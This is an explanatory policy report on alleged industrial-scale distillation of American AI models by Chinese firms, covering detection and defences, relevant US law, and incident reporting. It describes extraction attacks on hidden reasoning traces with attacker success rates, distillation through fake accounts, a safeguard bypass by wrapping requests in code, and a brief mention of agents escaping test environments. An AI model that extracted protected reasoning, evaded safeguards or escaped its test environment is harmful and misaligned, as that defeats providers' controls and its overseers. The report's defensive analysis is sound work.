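On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also claimed that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

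### What outsiders can verify

Every number in the table comes from a company that says it was a victim. Anthropic says it identified the culprits with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. An investigator would want this kind of evidence, but only Anthropic and those it shares the records with can check it. SCSP warns that the counts are unverified allegations. Its headline total of "at least 44.8 million" exchanges is slightly below the sum of its own figures for the four companies, which is 45.35 million.

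Even an accurate count of exchanges doesn't show how many ended up in training data. The three agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for software development. If so, some of the 13 million exchanges may come from employees fixing bugs, which would still break Anthropic's rules on access from China but isn't distillation.

The federal advisory has weight because the agencies behind it can draw on intelligence, but parts of it look careless. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August of that year. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong. The models they list for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so it is hard to see why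 Moonshot would have needed unauthorised access to it.

The best public evidence that the practice exists comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers described how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Such papers don't show how the researchers got access, or how much the best Chinese models depend on distillation.

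### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers use everywhere. The ministry said American developers had also distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

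The ministry has a point about double standards. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the more serious part of the complaint, the fake accounts. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their outputs to build competing models.

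DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. Reuters reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they told their American counterparts they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

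### How much distillation explains

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing gives some support to the second view. SCSP charts the best American and Chinese models on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up happened before the period they describe, and the gap then grew while the campaigns continued. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and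 SCSP read the values off a chart by eye. It also cautions that the cause of a narrowing gap can't be inferred from the gap itself.

If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February produced about 33 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on more than ten trillion, so the copied text would be a tiny share of the total. It could still matter a lot in the last stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. DeepSeek's share was only about 300 million tokens, so Claude alone probably doesn't explain its success.

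The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have paid about $4,500 for the exchanges that Anthropic counted, and even ten billion tokens would have cost only $150,000, so adding the purchase price barely changes the figure. The agencies' argument is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent without a teacher model. If an expert charged $50 to write one worked solution, 150,000 of them would cost $7.5 million. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the $5.6 million covered the final training run and left out earlier research.

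Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That holds for a student model that only imitates its teacher, but it is less certain for one that uses the teacher to grade its outputs or adds its own reinforcement learning afterwards. The Shanghai researchers shared part of his view, warning that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

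A developer could settle the question for its own model by training it twice, once with the American data and once without. Outsiders can't run that comparison, and none of the accused companies has an obvious reason to publish the results.

### Checking customers and limiting use

Providers try first to keep distillers from opening accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it says distillers exploited most often. This burdens students and small firms, who now have to prove who they are. The checks cover only the provider's direct customers, so if a customer resells access, the provider may never learn who wrote the prompts.

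As with weight theft, limits on each account do little against a large pool of accounts. The operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account over 45 days, which a programmer can make in a morning. In OpenAI's July case, the average was four requests per user, and a limit low enough to stop either operation would make the product useless.

Copying is easier to detect when providers look at accounts together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and timing are probably the work of one organisation. The federal agencies also advise providers to look for accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once,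 according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Many honest customers will match some of these signs. Anthropic has published no detection or false-alarm rates with its account of the campaigns, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

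| | Accounts | Flagged | Flagged and linked to other flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Honest customers | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | About 500 |
| Honest share of the total | 99.9% | 91% | 6% |

A provider that banned every flagged account would ban almost 100,000 honest customers along with 9,500 distillers. The last column adds a second test for whether a flagged account shares payment details or timing with others. If 90% of the flagged distillers and 0.5% of the flagged honest customers do, most of the accounts flagged by both tests are distillers, but the provider misses 1,450 distillers.

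The second test helps this much only if honest customers who fail the first aren't especially likely to fail the second, but some are. For example, a university group might pay for forty accounts with one card and run the same benchmark on all of them overnight. That group would look very much like a distiller on both tests, so someone should review the accounts before the provider closes them.

### Protecting the reasoning

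Hiding the reasoning trace works only if customers can't get the model to reveal it. The July campaign against OpenAI was an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that nobody had broken its encryption. But independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and recovered hidden reasoning in early July. Their attacks stopped working after they reported the problem and the companies responded.

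OpenAI tested its newer defences with automated attackers, built on six different models, that adapted to each refusal. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current answer, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OpenAI figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

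At those rates, 16,000 attempts on earlier reasoning would yield about 8,640 traces with the old safeguards and 32 with the new ones. The Shanghai experiment used about 5,000 answers, so 8,640 traces would be enough for useful training, but 32 would not. These rates are for attacks that OpenAI devised itself, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often, as the July findings showed.

Some of the protection makes work harder for honest developers. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that OpenAI's new models tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a developer's software edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it, and the model may have to redo it. Hidden reasoning also gives users less information about why an answer is wrong, and safety researchers outside the company can't study it.

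### Watermarks and altered answers

A watermark may help a provider prove that its model was distilled, though it can't prevent the distillation. For example, the provider's software could divide the vocabulary into two halves by a secret rule, so that ordinary text uses each half equally often, and make the model choose words from one half slightly more often. A student model trained on enough of that text may pick up a slight bias toward the same half. If the student uses that half 51% of the time, the provider needs about 40,000 tokens of its output to distinguish this from chance with a false-alarm rate near 1 in 30,000. Anyone can collect that much from a public chatbot in an afternoon. A competitor who rewrites the answers before training on them, or mixes in other text, will weaken the signal, and if the student's use of that half drops to 50.1%, the provider needs four million tokens.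 A watermark that is too strong can make the provider's model choose worse words for every user.

The federal agencies' most aggressive advice is to make the model's answers less useful. For accounts that a provider suspects of distillation, they propose shorter reasoning, varied explanations and inconsistent style. Help Net Security adds that providers can send these customers to a weaker model without telling them. Providers can alter the answers more for confirmed distillers.

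Secret changes are attractive because a distiller who has been banned knows to open another account, while one who receives slightly worse answers may keep collecting them. But the three agencies also report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect, designed to detect such measures, and software that switches to another route when one fails. Ordinary customers have neither, so they would be less likely to notice worse answers. In the invented example above, a provider that relied on the first test alone would secretly give worse answers to about ten honest customers for every distiller.

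Researchers who test models are particularly at risk. They send long series of similar prompts at all hours, which is the pattern the detectors are designed to find. If a provider secretly switched them to a weaker model, their results would be ruined without their knowing, and they might publish a safety score for a model they had never tested. A provider could avoid this by registering known researchers and exempting their accounts, but distillers would then have a reason to pose as researchers. Anthropic says security research programmes are already among the routes distillers exploit most.

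## What the law protects in an AI model

Congress has not passed a law specifically to stop people from stealing or copying AI models. Developers have to rely on older laws on trade secrets, copyright, patents, contracts and hacking, which fit some cases much better than others.

Suppose a developer has three problems. An employee copies files about how the company trains its models to a personal account and leaves for a rival. A hacker breaks into a server and takes the weights. A company in China buys answers from the developer's chatbot, against its terms of use, and trains a competing model on them. The table shows how useful each kind of American law would probably be in each case.

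| Law | Employee copies training files | Hacker takes weights | Foreign company trains on purchased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong | Strong, if the developer can find the hacker | Doubtful, because the developer sells the answers |
| Copyright | Strong for code and documents | Uncertain, because weights may have no human author | Weak |
| Patents | Rarely useful | Useful only if the thief uses a patented method in the US | Rarely useful |
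| Contract | Strong, because the employee signed a confidentiality agreement | None | A clear breach, but hard to enforce |
| Computer crime | Weak if the employee had permission to open the files | Strong | Uncertain, but stronger after a ban |
| Export controls and sanctions | Possible against foreign firms that benefit | Possible | Possible, if the government chooses |

In theory, the hacker faces at least as much legal liability as the employee. But the developer knows who the employee is and can usually sue him in a local court, while it may never identify the hacker.

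### What makes something a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner must prove that they took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that it is valuable because others don't have it. The owner must also show that someone used improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. It is lawful to learn a secret by reverse engineering or by working it out independently.

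Training files and weights easily meet this definition if the developer has guarded them, but a chatbot's answers don't, because anyone can buy them. The developer would have to argue that the secret is the model behind the answers, and that the foreign company obtained it through misrepresentation by opening accounts under false names.

The closest precedent for distillation may be *Compulife v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes on a website, and a rival used a bot to collect millions of them. The court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public. The ruling helps AI developers whose models are distilled, but the bot had copied part of Compulife's database. A distilled model has its own weights rather than copies of the original's, and its owner would say they had only studied a product they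 paid for.

A developer has a better claim over its model's hidden reasoning, because someone who tricks the model into revealing it is defeating a security measure. No court appears to have ruled on either claim.

### The Ding case

The best-known prosecution over AI secrets involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan.

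Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

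Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In an order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge wrote that the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" between May 2022 and April 2023 that he would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but he did so in late 2023, months after he finished copying.

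On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release for the seven thefts. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". The range may have been so low because federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to prove when the owner still has its files.

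The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Suing the new employer

A developer usually cares more about the rival that benefits from its secrets than about the engineer who took them, but the rival is harder to sue. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing its trade secrets, a month after suing a former xAI employee. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that the judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again.

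On 15 June Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's revised trade secret complaint against OpenAI for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets.

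The judge ruled on the complaint before any trial, so the decision doesn't settle whether Li took anything. It does show how hard these cases are to start. Evidence that a rival used stolen training methods is normally in the rival's own systems, and a company generally can't demand to see it until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

### When the owner's security becomes evidence

Ding's defence relied heavily on arguing that the documents weren't legally trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The jury rejected this argument even though Ding had been uploading files for almost a year, so security measures can be reasonable without being perfect.

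A developer does have to take measures to keep its weights secret, though. If it sued a rival over stolen weights, the rival's lawyers could ask for records of who had access to them. If researchers had kept copies on their laptops, the lawyers could point out that RAND's security levels rule this out from SL2 upwards, and argue that the developer had not treated the weights as a secret. If the developer had followed RAND's advice, its own lawyers could cite the security levels to argue that it had.

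A judge probably wouldn't expect a developer to have reached SL5, RAND's highest security level. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer had taken cheap, widely recommended measures. A developer that told the public it required two people to approve access to its weights, and then let engineers skip the check, would be in a worse position than one that had promised nothing. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise against publishing any.

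Providers don't yet have a comparable federal standard for guarding against distillation. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced on 22 October 2026, would have NIST define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they are developed, but not for developing them. The House has referred the bill to its science committee.

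### Copyright and patents

To win a copyright case, a plaintiff must show that it owns an original work with a human author and that the defendant copied protected parts of it. Engineers write training code and internal documents, so an employee who copies them has probably infringed copyright as well as stolen trade secrets.

It is harder to say who wrote a model's weights. People choose the data and the training method, but software sets each of the trillion numbers. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system can't be the author of a copyrighted work. That case was about a picture, and no court seems to have decided whether the human choices behind a set of weights are enough for copyright, so a developer suing a hacker would be wise to put its trade secret claim first.

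Copyright is even less useful against distillation. A chatbot's answer may have no human author, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights the companies have in it. Copyright also protects the wording of a text, not the skill behind it, and a student model that learns to fix bugs from a million answers may not reproduce any of them.

Unlike trade secret and copyright law, patent law protects an owner even against a rival who came up with the invention independently. The owner needs to prove only that the rival used it. But the owner has to publish the invention to get the patent, so patents are poorly suited to training methods the owner wants to keep secret. American patents also don't stop anyone from training a model in China. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court held that merely applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data doesn't qualify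 for a patent.

### Broken terms and false names

If the foreign company in the example accepted terms that forbid training a competing model, it has plainly broken its contract. To recover money, the developer has to prove who accepted the terms and what the breach cost. The account may belong to a reseller, and even if the developer wins in the United States, a Chinese court may not enforce the judgment.

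The loss is also hard to calculate, because the developer may have been paid for the exchanges. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged 2,000 tokens, they would have cost about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens. To claim much more, Anthropic would have to show that the resulting models took customers from it.

A court might also refuse to enforce a contract that gives a company copyright-like control over material whose copyright it doesn't own. In 2024 a California judge dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from the site. The judge reasoned in part that X was trying to use its terms to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users. AI developers don't own copyright in their chatbots' answers either, so a distiller could make a similar argument.

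The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids entering a computer without permission or going beyond the permission one has. A hacker who breaks into a server clearly violates it, but an employee who misuses his access may not. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he had permission to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. A researcher who took training files he had permission to open could use the same defence, though he could still be guilty of stealing trade secrets.

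A paying customer also has permission, and breaking the terms of use is probably not a crime by itself. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A provider that suspects distillation therefore has a much stronger case if it sends a written demand before closing the accounts and the customer then returns under false names.

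### Sanctions without a trial

The US government can penalise a foreign company without proving its case to a jury. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The department said the start-up programme MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning.

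This was the second use of the law and the first against Chinese companies, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A week later China's Ministry of Commerce proposed its own sanctions for foreigners accused of infringing Chinese trade secrets, including bans on trade and investment. American developers could be targets, since the ministry also accuses them of distilling Chinese models.

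The government could apply the American law to distillation only by calling it theft of a trade secret, the same doubtful claim a developer would have to make in court. Officials could instead use emergency economic powers or the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. A listed company could still run and sell its distilled model.

So far the government has mostly made threats. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones.

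Commerce added no companies to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. It then listed an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and several companies connected with Megaspeed, a cloud provider that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Alibaba is among the companies accused of distillation, but this listing was about chips, and Alibaba calls it a mistake. As of early December, no Chinese laboratory appears to have been sanctioned for distillation.

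The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Although a hacker wouldn't have applied for a licence, the rule could have let prosecutors charge someone who sent weights abroad without having to prove that the weights were a trade secret.

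The same November rule tightened controls on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, which may slow Chinese developers more than any lawsuit over copying. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

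### The distillation bill in Congress

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It addresses foreign adversaries that extract "key technical features" from closed American models. A draft described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions on them.

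The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill had apparently gone no further by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

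Critics object that the bill relies too much on breaches of terms of use, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time, so it could alter what counts as an attack. The article proposes requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also proposes a public summary of the evidence against each company the government names. The summary would be an improvement because outsiders currently have to trust the developers' own counts.

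Whether Congress needs to act is in dispute. According to 何, a White House memo found the trade secret and computer-crime laws inadequate against large-scale extraction. Ryan Fedasiuk argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that Washington already has the legal tools it needs. Both views could be right, because a developer might lose in court on facts that would be enough for the president to impose sanctions.

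### Who may learn from whose work

AI developers trained their models on books, articles and code, often without asking, and told courts that this was fair use, an exception to copyright. Many authors find it hard to sympathise when the same companies ask for protection against competitors who train on their models' answers. A judge found that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Such a competitor could also claim fair use, arguing that it bought the answers and only learned from them.

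The developers' best reply is that they are complaining about fraud. If a provider bans a company and the company returns under 500 false names, the provider has been deceived whether or not anyone owns the model's answers. Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions for this kind of fraud, notes that every AI laboratory uses distillation and thinks the government should leave the technique alone. The developers' reply is weaker from a developer whose own software ignored websites' terms or got around their attempts to block it.

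Developers can also argue that a distilled model competes directly with the original. In 2025 a Delaware judge rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing research tool. But that material was protected by copyright, which probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Many writers also say that chatbots compete with them.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to give developers a new right to own what their models write, but it does little to justify tolerating fake accounts. Under Fedasiuk's approach, a foreign company that bought a model's answers under its own name and trained on them would risk a lawsuit for breach of contract, but not sanctions.

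## Reporting incidents and sharing threat information

A developer that catches an intruder can repair its systems and tell nobody. But the same intruder may be inside another laboratory, and the government can't warn anyone about a break-in it doesn't know about. In the United States, most ways of sharing this information are voluntary, and the few legal duties to report differ widely in how they treat stolen model weights.

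### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in which every participant gives and receives information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the incident and recovering from it.

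Suppose a laboratory discovers that wrapping a request in computer code gets it past the safeguards on the laboratory's model. Telling other laboratories so they can test their own models is sharing threat information. Blocking such requests is responding. If someone has already used the technique to attack a power company, and a law gives the laboratory three days to notify a named agency, that notice is reporting.

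Confusing the sharing of threat information with incident reporting can stop companies from sharing. Under the planned US rule for critical infrastructure, a company must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. Suppose an engineer tells an industry exchange on Monday that someone may have read the company's model weights, and the company confirms it on Thursday. A regulator could cite Monday's message as evidence that the 72 hours began then and had run out. The company's lawyers would then tell engineers to write nothing until they were certain, and other laboratories would get the warning three days later.

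A company can also wrongly assume that sharing threat information fulfils its legal duty to report. The Forum told NIST's May 2026 workshop that it has no part in mandatory reporting, so a developer that has told only the Forum hasn't told any authority. It is equally risky to assume that reporting brings help, because an agency may have a form for receiving reports but nobody available to act on them.

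### One report through CISA's playbook

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to it, and what it may do with the information. A developer could report an incident like the earlier example, in which a server with access to a 2-terabyte model sent 300 gigabytes to an unknown address over 12 days.

The developer first writes down what it knows. The playbook's checklist covers how and when the developer noticed the problem, which models and systems are affected, what the intruder did, and what the developer has tried so far. Technical details, such as the unknown address, are the most useful part because other companies can search their own logs for them. CISA doesn't need the weights or customers' conversations. The developer has to remove any personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

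Next, the developer marks the report under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use worldwide. Red limits a report to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, green opens it to the wider security community, and clear removes all limits. The developer might mark the full report amber and the address green. The labels have no legal force of their own.

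The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) provides legal protection for sharing threat information. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the law exempts shared threat information from antitrust liability and freedom of information requests. The sender also keeps its legal privilege and trade secret protection, which matters a great deal if the report describes how the developer stores its model weights. To get full protection from lawsuits, the developer generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's official channel, so an informal call to another agency may not be enough.

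The law protects "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of what an intruder stole, so a report of stolen weights fits well. A report of distillation fits less well because the law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so a developer would also have to point to the fake accounts. A report of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice by mistake probably isn't covered.

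CISA then checks the report and compares it with others. It may recognise the address from an attack on a different company, warn other likely victims, help a software vendor fix the flaw, or publish an advisory without naming the developer. Depending on the markings and the channel, the information may go to other federal agencies, the companies in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and foreign governments. The 2015 law names seven departments and offices that should receive indicators quickly, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. It mostly limits these agencies to using the information for cybersecurity, but it also lets prosecutors use it in trade secret and espionage cases.

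All of this is at CISA's discretion, because the playbook sets out only what the agency *may* do. The developer might get a useful warning in return or hear nothing.

### The exercises behind the playbook

About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook through two tabletop exercises. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024. Over four hours, more than 50 participants talked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI and worked out who should share information with whom. Scale AI, which prepares training data, hosted the second in San Francisco that September. Participants discussed an incident at a financial company and could comment on a draft of the playbook.

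CISA doesn't appear to have published how long each team took to share information or what each team withheld, so outsiders can't tell whether the second exercise went better than the first. Exercises are a good way to find out whether people know whom to call, but they are a poor test of whether a company would report a real break-in, because a simulated one carries no risk of lawsuits or press coverage.

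### The Forum's exchange

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as a new way around their safeguards;
- threats, such as the methods of a group trying to gain access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in hacking or biological weapons.

The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. A member can use a rival's warning to test its own safeguards or improve its response plans, but not to copy a product feature.

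According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used shared material to develop guidance and test data for handling questions that could serve either research or an attack. It planned a pilot with developers outside its membership, and in May it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

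The Forum says the exchange led its members to make concrete improvements, but it gives no example that an outsider could check. It hasn't said how many warnings members exchanged, how fast they arrived or whether any stopped an attack. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The update that followed gave examples of what members share but no figures.

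The Forum could publish the number of warnings shared each year and the median time before a recipient acted on one, without revealing any jailbreaks. The summer's escapes, in which agents broke out of their test environments, would also be a good test of whether sharing warnings works. If the first laboratory to see an escape warned the others, they had a chance to check their own test environments. Neither the Forum nor its members seem to have said publicly whether that laboratory gave a warning.

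The exchange's members do not include xAI, the Chinese developers, or the hospitals and banks that use AI models, so a bank that discovers a new prompt injection attack has to find another way to warn people.

### The centre that hasn't opened

The Action Plan proposed a wider body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Many industries already have an ISAC, usually a non-profit through which member companies exchange warnings about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would set up the AI-ISAC with NIST's AI centre and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

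In February 2026, more than six months later, Nick Andersen of CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" between government and industry but knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

Some of the delay may come from disagreement over whether anyone needs a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing ones. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, is one of those centres and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument has merit. A hospital that already receives warnings from its industry's centre may not want to join a second one, and companies take years to trust a new group with embarrassing information. The existing centres are weaker on problems specific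 to AI models, since few of their members have trained one. A small team of AI specialists that sent warnings to every existing centre might give most of the benefit without a new membership organisation.

### Why companies keep quiet

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), Sean McGregor, who works on the AI Incident Database, argues that companies stay quiet partly because a warning can become evidence against them. The accident records a company needs to make its product safer are the same records a customer suing over the product needs. He thinks security incidents are commercially easier to share because companies already work together against attackers. That helps explain why the playbook and most of the Forum's categories concern attacks and misuse, while there is no comparable channel for reporting biased or unreliable products.

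The 2015 law is the main attempt to deal with liability, but companies can't rely on it for long. It expired on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress restored it six weeks later, let it lapse again early in 2026, and then extended it to 30 September and later to 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) says the main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants changes to protect free speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the law in force until 2035, but the Senate's version was still stalled in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

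A law that may expire in a few weeks is little help to a lawyer who has to approve a multi-year agreement. The uncertainty also affects the Action Plan, which relies heavily on the cooperation this law makes possible, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

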